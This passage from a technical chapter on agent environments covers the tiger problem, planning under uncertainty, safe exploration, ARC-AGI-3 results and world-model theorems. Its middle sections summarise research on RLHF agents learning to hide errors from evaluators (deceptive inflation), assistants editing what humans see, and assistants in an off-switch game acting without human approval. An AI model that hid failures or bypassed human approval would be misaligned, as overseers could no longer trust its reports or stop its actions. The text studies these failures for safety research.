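and opening is now worth about +6.7. The break-even belief is 10/11, or about 0.91. A growl on the other side would have cancelled the first and put the agent back at 0.5, so all that matters is the lead, meaning the number of growls on one side minus the number on the other.

| Lead | Belief in the likelier side | Value of opening the other door |
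|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Even when opening a door has positive value, listening longer can be better. If the agent gets to open only one door, and later points count in full, waiting for a lead of 3 earns about 5.2 points on average after subtracting the points lost by listening, against about 4.0 for a lead of 2. The more usual version, set out in the lecture page *POMDP Example*, has the same doors and growls, but opening a door resets the problem and the agent plays again. Time spent on one tiger then delays the next reward, so the agent should accept weaker evidence. A lead of 2 earns about 1.08 points per step, and a lead of 3 about 0.98.

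An agent without memory knows only the latest growl, which indicates the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time, however many growls came before. It therefore loses at least 6.5 points on average each time it opens a door. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because that can change when the agent opens a door but not how much it knows at that point. Its best policy in the repeated problem is to listen forever, losing one point at every step.

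In the tiger problem, listening doesn't affect the tiger. It is useful only because it helps the agent make a better decision later, and in a fully observable environment the agent would lose a point for no benefit. Partial observability therefore affects which actions are good, as well as what the agent needs to store. A coding agent that opens a file before editing it, or a doctor who orders a blood test before prescribing, is also giving up some time or resources to get information.

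This also begins to distinguish diagnosis from refinery control, although the two tasks have identical rows. A diagnosis program has to decide whether each test is worth its cost and discomfort, whereas most of a refinery's gauges report continuously at no extra cost. Both programs need something like a belief state, but the diagnosis program must decide far more often when to look. The observability column shows that information is missing, but not how expensive or uncomfortable it would be to get.

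### When the evaluator cannot see

Russell and Norvig define observability by what the agent's sensors can detect, and PEAS has no entry for what the agent's evaluator can see. Russell and Norvig advise scoring states of the environment, but an evaluator can only score what they observe or infer. An agent trained on such scores can gain by changing what the evaluator observes, even if it leaves the scoring mechanism alone.

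*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) lists partially observed goals among the causes of reward hacking, with the example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. Evaluators can also have a limited view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2017 in which people rating a simulated robot hand misread its movements.

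Lang and colleagues turned this into a theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's judgements. In its simple form, a person compares two courses of events and picks the better one. A program infers from many such choices how much each course is worth, and then trains the agent to maximize that worth. The standard model says that a person prefers course $s$ to course $s'$ with probability

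$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))\big),$$

where $G$ is the true total reward, or return, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better course. If people see everything, enough comparisons determine $G$ up to a constant, and training aims at the right target.

When the person sees only a log, they form a belief about what happened and prefer the course with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this, so it recovers a different function, $G_{\text{obs}}$, the return a person would expect after reading the log. Training therefore maximizes a policy's average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than its average true return, $J$.

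The agent in this model sees the complete state, so its environment is fully observable by the textbook's criterion, and nothing in the table would indicate a problem.

Lang and colleagues identify two kinds of failure, both relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates the agent's results by more on average, and the apparent return goes up.
- Overjustification: the evaluator underestimates the agent's results by less on average, but the true return goes down. The agent has spent something real on making a good impression.

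They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policies do not look best to the evaluator. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than a truly optimal one, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. A larger difference requires a larger overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller underestimate, which is overjustification.

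The proof assumes that the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the evaluator does not know which policy produced the log. An evaluator who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about it could work out its average return without any observations, and so would make no systematic error. The theorem does not quantify the damage. A policy counts as "deceptive" here if it does better in training by inducing false beliefs, whether or not it intends to deceive.

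In one worked example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, attempt it normally, or attempt it with the error messages switched off. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely assumes the agent skipped the step and rates that above a visible error, so training favours hiding errors.

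The other example reverses the problem. The agent has to install Python and then the NumPy library, and the default log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. When a simulated evaluator was 90% confident that the missing output meant success, the trained agent didn't install NumPy. When the evaluator was only 10% confident, the agent installed it and produced the detailed log. The best policy in both cases was to install NumPy with the default log. Advice to make evaluators more suspicious is therefore incomplete, since suspicion also produces bad policies.

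One remedy is to tell the learning program what the evaluator can see and what they are likely to conclude from it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four variants of the two examples, and the standard method had failed in all four. The new method reached the true optimum in three, though the theory had not guaranteed one of these successes, which they attributed to luck. In the fourth, the agent went on hiding errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same with or without the error messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal that the evaluator valued the two differently. Even where the feedback is informative enough, the method needs a model of each evaluator's beliefs. According to a further theorem, small errors in that model do little harm, provided that the comparisons would otherwise determine the return.

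These problems are deliberately tiny and use a simulated evaluator. Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which language models learned to behave deceptively when trained on partial observations or on the judgements of people who were short of time. Time matters because a reviewer with ten minutes to check a log of several thousand lines sees only part of it, even if every line is available. The experiments show that the effect is real, but the models are old by now, so the results don't establish how large it is in current agents, which do far more of their work out of sight.

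### Assistants that share the human's goal

The agent in Lang and colleagues' model maximizes apparent return, and that goal might explain why it hides things from the human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines mathematically whether an agent that wants what the human wants would still have a reason to hide anything. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. In the paper's version, each of them also sees only part of the world.

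The first result in the analysis is hopeful because the optimal assistant reveals its errors. In the example, an assistant is installing CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does not run it and scores 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an average score of 0.5. The human in this game uses the information to make a decision that benefits them both, whereas in RLHF the human used it to award marks.

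But Emmons and colleagues also found cases in which the optimal assistant interferes with what the human sees. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward while giving the human strictly more information. They found three reasons for such interference.

**The assistant has information it cannot share directly.** Suppose a human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If the assistant can influence the human only by removing items from the list, it should remove the incompatible versions. The human, who takes the list at face value, then installs one that works. The assistant no longer has this reason to remove items if it has no private information or can freely share all of it.

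**The assistant wants to learn the human's preferences.** Suppose the human is choosing between two similar computers and will pick the one she likes better. The assistant can learn which type she prefers by making one of them look like a different type, and it can use that later when it chooses for her. Here too, the assistant would not need to do this if it and the human could communicate freely with each other.

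**The human makes mistakes.** Emmons and colleagues use the same S-shaped model of choice as in RLHF. One of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page gives both values, while a short summary says only which option is better. A human who reads the summary chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and averages about 3.93 (taking $\beta = 1$). With the full manual, she often picks the worse option when the difference is only 1, and averages about 3.86, so the optimal assistant gives her the summary.

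In the list example, a human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because she can infer that any missing version is incompatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well as for single actions, and prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids it at the policy level. This result requires the human to interpret everything in light of the assistant's policy. In the two-computer example, she would have to signal by picking the computer she likes less, which they consider implausible.

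Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even though the interference may leave her less certain. But a user who receives a shortened list from an unfamiliar assistant doesn't know its policy, and can't tell from the list whether the editing was helpful or deceptive. Emmons and colleagues also doubt that a text channel solves everything, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

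### The partially observable off-switch game

An assistant's private information also affects whether it should let a human stop it. In the original model, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. If the human is rational and knows everything relevant, waiting is never worse than acting, because she will stop only the actions she dislikes.

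Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant does. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant does not, but it knows whether the deletion program it has obtained is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0. The payoffs for running it are:

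| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human knows only her version number. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has a negative expected payoff, and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, with the human still refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0. The average is then $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$, which is the best they can do. The optimal assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though it has exactly the human's goals and she is perfectly rational.

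The sizes of the payoffs explain this behavior. Running legacy code on the wrong system loses only 1 point, but running modern code on the wrong system crashes the computer, so the assistant acts alone when a mistake would do little harm and asks when it would do a lot.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait, at no loss, if the human's information includes everything relevant in its own. If instead the assistant's information includes everything relevant in the human's, it never needs to wait. Between these cases, telling the human more can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant waits for only one of the two types of code. Her extra knowledge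 allows a better division of labour, in which she decides less often.

Communication can backfire in the same way. In the file example, one word from the assistant, "legacy" or "modern", would convey everything it knows. The human could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could wait every time. But Garber and colleagues show that when the assistant has more to report than the channel can carry, adding a single possible message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

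Their model has only one step, a rational human and shared payoffs, and it assumes that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. One could also ask why anyone should object, since the assistant bypasses the human only when that raises the payoff she wants to maximize. They answer that the payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one she would choose. Her power to refuse then protects what the function omits, but a calculation based on that function gives this protection no weight.

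## What changes when outcomes are uncertain or the rules are unknown?

An agent that can see the whole state may still not know what its next action will do. The outcome may depend on chance, or the agent may not know the rules. When the agent knows the rules, chance plays no part, and nothing else moves, a fixed sequence of actions is enough. For example, a vacuum agent that starts in square A with both squares dirty can suck, move right, and suck again.

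### Plans and policies

A little randomness can spoil such a plan. *Search with Uncertainty*, Hahsler's course slides on Russell and Norvig's textbook, illustrates this with the textbook's "erratic" vacuum world. Sucking at a dirty square cleans it and sometimes cleans the neighbouring square too, while sucking at a clean square sometimes deposits dirt. The old sequence can fail if the first suck cleans both squares, because the last suck may then make B dirty again. The agent needs a plan with a branch, in which it sucks, looks, and goes on to B only if B is still dirty.

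A program can find such a plan by searching an AND-OR tree, which has two kinds of branching. The plan needs only one good action at each point where the agent chooses, but it has to reach the goal from every possible outcome of that action. These plans grow quickly, since ten steps with two outcomes each can require 1,024 branches. For large problems, Hahsler suggests acting, observing, and dealing only with what has happened. A policy also avoids the long list of branches, because it needs only one entry per state, however many branches lead there.

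Responding to failures can make a large difference. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which works with probability 0.95. A fixed plan succeeds only if all ten work, and the chance of that is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Now suppose the agent notices failures and may retry each step once. A step then defeats it only if both attempts fail, so it completes the task with probability

$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{10} \approx 0.975.$$

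The retries add at most half an action on average. Over a hundred steps, the fixed plan succeeds 0.6% of the time, compared with 78% for the agent that retries.

This calculation assumes that the agent detects every failure, that a failure does no lasting harm, and that the second attempt is independent of the first. If one failure in five goes unnoticed or can't be repaired, success over ten steps drops from 97.5% to about 89%. Independence is often the weakest assumption, since a command that failed because a package was missing will fail again if the agent just reruns it. The agent should therefore retry when a failure is due to chance, but investigate when the cause is hidden.

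### The average and the worst case

Requiring a plan to succeed on every branch means planning for the worst case, whereas maximizing the expected score means planning for the average, and this can lead to a different choice. Suppose a taxi can take a motorway, which takes 30 minutes on 95% of days and 90 minutes on the rest, or a back road that always takes 50 minutes. The motorway is faster on average, at 33 minutes, but the back road has the better worst case.

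If the passenger's flight closes in an hour, taking the motorway looks reckless. This doesn't rule out using averages, because the performance measure may have left out the flight. If a missed flight counts as 500 extra minutes, the motorway's average rises to 58 minutes and the back road is better on both criteria.

Planning for the worst case is useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities, and rare disasters usually have the least data. But it prevents the agent from acting on strong evidence. In the tiger problem, no number of growls makes the tiger's position certain, so an agent that judges each door by its worst outcome will never open one. The guarantee from worst-case planning also covers only the outcomes the designer listed.

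### Mistaking luck for skill

One family of learning programs works only if the environment is deterministic. These programs learn from a log of past runs, without acting in the environment themselves. A network learns to predict which action an agent took, given the state and the return, meaning the total reward over the rest of the run. The operator then asks for a high return, and the network chooses actions that preceded high returns in the log. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021.

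*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed how this fails when returns depend on chance. Its simplest example has three actions. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average returns. The milder gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The logged data come from an agent that chose among the three at random.

Suppose the operator asks for a return of 1. Of the logged runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the mild gamble and won. The network copies those proportions, so its average return is

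$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17,$$

although it could have had 1 every time. The runs in which the same gamble lost are not among those it imitates. A larger log would contain the same proportions, so it would not help. Asking for more than 1 makes matters worse if a gamble ever paid that much, because the safe action never appears in such a run.

Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of training reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the chance events in it turned out. A goal of high return usually fails this condition. Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs so that knowing a run's group does not help predict the environment's next state. It then labels each run with its group's average return, so that lost gambles lower the label on winning ones.

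In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a win is worth 1, the ordinary method averaged at most 0.57, while ESPER averaged 0.81. Training the ordinary method on all 5 million logged frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its score. A third program, which estimates the long-run value of each action, scored 0.70 on 2048 and solved the gambling example perfectly. So knowing that an environment is stochastic rules out one design but leaves a choice among the others. On deterministic robot-locomotion tasks, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed similarly. Most standard benchmarks for learning from logs were deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

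The textbook's classification would not have helped a designer predict one of the failures, though. Paster and colleagues also used the board game Connect Four, with an opponent that plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can win by sound play, or by stacking four pieces on the right and hoping the opponent doesn't block them. The paper reports the ordinary method's average score inconsistently, as 0.8 out of 1 in its results table but no more than 0.2 in its text. ESPER scored 0.99. Russell and Norvig's definition counts this game as deterministic because the only uncertainty comes from another player, so a designer who relied on it would have expected the ordinary method to work.

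Yang and colleagues, in *Dichotomy of Control*, later found an error in the original proof, and Paster and colleagues corrected it. The guarantee requires an agent that remembers the whole run, but ESPER worked well in practice without this memory. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) addressed the problem in driving. The experiments are small and the method is several years old, but the same mistake can arise wherever a program learns only from successes. For example, a coding agent trained only on transcripts that ended with passing tests would also learn from those that passed because of a lucky guess.

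### Exploring without a map

In all these examples, somebody could write down the odds, but an agent that does not know the rules can't predict the result of any action, so at first it cannot plan. It has to work out the rules by acting and observing what happens. For a deterministic maze with an unknown layout, Hahsler describes an agent that tries each untried move, records where it led, and walks back when it has nothing left to try. It explores nearby places first because it has to travel physically to each place it explores.

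Walking back is possible only if the maze has no one-way drops. Hahsler's condition is that the world be "safely explorable": either no action is irreversible, or the agent can perceive the irreversible ones in time to avoid them. (Irreversible actions also cause trouble when the rules are known, which is a matter for the next section.)

Every exploration method needs some such condition. For example, two mazes may look identical up to a fork. In one, the left corridor leads to the exit and the right corridor to a pit, and in the other the exit and pit are swapped. Any rule for choosing a corridor, including tossing a coin, risks the pit in at least one maze.

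### What an agent can guarantee in the long run

One might settle for an agent that makes mistakes at first but eventually acts optimally, whatever the environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, examined whether such an agent can exist. They considered every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. Let $V^*_t$ be the best discounted reward obtainable from the agent's position at time $t$, and $V^\pi_t$ what its policy actually obtains from there, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_t - V^\pi_t$ shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap does:

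$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left( V^*_t - V^\pi_t \right) = 0.$$

The weak version allows serious mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time.

No agent is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting rule. Weak optimality is possible under the usual geometric discounting, but only for an agent that no ordinary program can implement. It is impossible under one rule that gives more weight to the distant future.

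The proof for the strong version uses two environments with the same two actions, "up" and "down". In the first, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none, so an agent that is optimal in the limit must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second environment is identical until after the agent has stopped. From then on, a long enough unbroken run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it receives at most 1/2, while the best policy has a value of at least 3/4.

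The weakly optimal agent that Lattimore and Hutter construct avoids this by exploring in random bursts that become longer but rarer. Between bursts, it acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen so far.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves strong optimality if its planning horizon is bounded. This is compatible with the 2011 theorem because the theorem covers only agents whose next action is determined by their history, and Inq sometimes explores at random. The probability that it explores depends on the expected information gain and shrinks towards zero.

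These definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could do there would be better.

### Why trying everything is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argued that the guarantee not only allows such an end but makes the agent seek out every danger that stays within reach.

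The first step is to show that a strongly optimal agent must keep repeating every course of action that it keeps getting the opportunity to try. Suppose it tries one of them only finitely many times. Then there is a possible environment that matches all its experience so far, but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward for ever. The agent would never discover this and would fall short in that environment, contrary to the guarantee. The argument assumes that the true environment doesn't already provide near-maximal reward for ever, since the agent would then have nothing left to look for.

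The second step is that repeated risks accumulate. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. So, with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or destruction becomes unreachable, a condition Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents. An agent that refuses to test a possibly fatal action, such as jumping from a height to see whether it can fly, gives up any claim to asymptotic optimality.

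"Incapacitated" is a loaded word for the second possibility. If an operator permanently fenced off a cliff, the agent could no longer be destroyed by falling off it, and few people would call that a loss. Cohen and colleagues reply that a capable agent in the real world would lose much of its ordinary capacity if it had no way at all to destroy itself. The theorem also gives no time limit, so the danger could be far off in practice.

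The best response is probably to give up the guarantee. An agent that maximizes its expected score given its beliefs, as Russell and Norvig's rational agent does, can decide that another test isn't worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 from some unknown time onward, or never gives any. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving one from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying that action at the first step is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action ever giving a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop trying, even though it may miss higher rewards.

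### Recoverable worlds and mentors

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. The agent can then recover from every mistake, and the only drawback of trying everything is the time it takes. A simulator that can be reset satisfies the assumption, and a coding agent's disposable container more or less does too, but a live customer-service system does not. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption to childhood, when parents try to arrange the world so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

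Where the assumption fails, the agent needs some knowledge of danger that doesn't come from its own accidents. Cohen and colleagues survey several ways to provide it. Some designers let the agent explore in a simulator first, which is safe but teaches it only about the dangers the simulator includes. Others restrict it to actions that will probably let it return to where it was, which requires a model of the environment good enough to predict the return. Others change the objective, for instance by penalizing variable rewards or by maximizing the worst expected reward among all models still consistent with the data. An agent can also copy an expert, or ask for help when it is unsure.

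Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs. They prove that its probability of deferring shrinks to zero and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that people trust on the task, and needn't be good at earning rewards.

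The test environment for Mentee was a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points a step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee, because real mentors rarely know every trap.

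Mentee's guarantee does not cover its own decisions, so it can still enter a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief. A supervisor could instead veto dangerous actions as they come up, and Cohen and colleagues think this is better wherever the supervisor can recognize the danger. They argue for a mentor because people avoid many complicated hazards they can't recognize by doing what they usually do.

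### Games without instructions

The most prominent current test of learning unknown rules is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an Undo, and selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, but people can solve every game. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

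These games are deterministic, static and discrete by the textbook's dimensions, so the main difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the rules. It can usually recover from a bad move with only a few extra actions. The benchmark therefore measures how fast an agent learns when exploration is fairly safe, and barely tests whether it can avoid traps.

The player has to discover the goal from the game rather than from a person, so the games also count against a suggestion in the textbook's fourth edition that an unknown performance measure makes a task multi-agent.

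An agent scores by completing levels in few actions. *Schema* (2026), a paper on learning such games, explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets about a quarter of the credit. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for official testing, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

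In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* put the best AI systems below 1%. (An earlier preview, on different games, had a top score of 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).) In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these scores for one new model on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
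| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The games and the model are the same in both columns, but the agent retains more of its own experiments with the Provider Adapter harness. This matters a great deal when experiments are its only way to learn the rules.

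OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the model could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Scores are comparable only when they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and now reports results from both harnesses.

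Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level. Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to the textbook approach to an unknown environment, which is to learn a model of the rules and then plan with it.

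The approach is especially efficient in a deterministic game, where seeing a key's effect once shows what it will always do in the same situation. Learning is much slower when effects are random. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an action that works 95% of the time from one that works 90% of the time takes about 400 trials of each.

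## What changes when an action affects later choices?

In a sequential environment, an action earns a reward and also leaves the agent in a new state, from which later rewards may be easier or harder to get. An agent that looks only at the next reward can therefore choose badly, even if it sees the whole state and knows all the rules. This wouldn't be a problem in an episodic environment.

### The Bellman equation

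The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the highest discounted return that an agent can expect to earn from that state onwards. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, which is all that matters in a one-shot choice. The second term is the expected value of the next state, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0$, that term disappears and the agent treats every choice as one-shot. An agent that knows the value of every state needs to look only one step ahead, because those values already account for all later rewards.

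Suppose an agent can collect 1 point at every step from now on, or get nothing now and 2 points at every later step. The first option is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and the second is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the second is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. The totals are 10 and 18 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 1.43 and 0.86 when $\gamma = 0.3$.

If the higher income starts only after $k$ unpaid steps, the condition becomes $2\gamma^k > 1$. For a wait of ten steps, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.933, and for a hundred steps about 0.993. Calling a task "sequential" doesn't specify $\gamma$, so the designer's choice of $\gamma$ determines whether waiting is worthwhile. A designer who picks 0.99 because it looks close to 1 makes a hundred-step wait not worthwhile, even though it would double the agent's income forever.

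To solve the equation, a program can start with a value of zero for every state and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. This is called value iteration, and each pass extends the look-ahead by one step. Suppose that in the example the agent can switch to the higher income at any step, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. With a look-ahead of two steps, collecting now is worth 1.9 and switching is worth 1.8, so the agent collects. With three steps, collecting now is worth 2.71 and switching is worth 3.42, so the agent switches. A short look-ahead can therefore make an agent favor immediate reward even when its discount factor is high.

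### Does a sequential task require a model of the world?

An agent does not need to know the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ in the Bellman equation. Model-free reinforcement learning estimates from experience how good each action is, without predicting which state the action will lead to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one.

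*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that this route has a limit. The paper uses "world model" to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. The term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.

Their agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as a series of repair steps. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who has the policy of such an agent can compute estimates $\hat{P}$ of the transition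 probabilities whose errors satisfy

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, suppose an action sometimes works, and the agent must commit in advance to getting either more than six successes in ten attempts or at most six. If it chooses more than six, but chooses at most seven when the alternative is more than seven, and it is perfectly competent, then the action works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More attempts would narrow the range.

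An agent that is perfect up to depth 51 must encode a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, this error bound rises only to 0.14. For a transition probability of 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be highly competent in this sense without having learned that an action causes an accident once in a hundred tries.

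The theorem also requires the environment to be finite and fully observable, with probabilities that do not change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out environments with traps. Its policy must be deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to the settings in its title and to less general agents.

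In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent performed well on average.

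Their second theorem concerns short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met by the next state. Even a perfect policy for such an agent isn't enough to derive any useful bound on the transition probabilities. We may learn from the policy that one action is more likely than another to reach a state, but both probabilities could still be high or low.

The first theorem requires the agent to pursue many different goals as well as have long horizons. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) examined an agent that is optimal for only one reward function. They showed that someone who knows nothing about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions would learn exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about it from being told which policy is optimal.

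The proof is close to a counting argument. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ deterministic policies without memory, and almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore leaves $1/m^n$ of the environments possible. With three states and two actions, this gives 3 bits of information, but a full description of the environment requires 12 independent probabilities.

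The result assumes full observability, rewards that depend only on the state, and a starting point at which all transition probabilities are equally plausible. The number of bits is the same for every discount factor and every horizon, including a single step if the agent may start in any state. So an optimal policy for one sequential task need not carry more information about the world than one for a set of one-shot choices. A designer can't conclude that an agent needs a detailed model just because its task is sequential, but a requirement to handle many multi-step goals is much stronger evidence that it does. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the information, and neither result shows that the agent uses it to plan.

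### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

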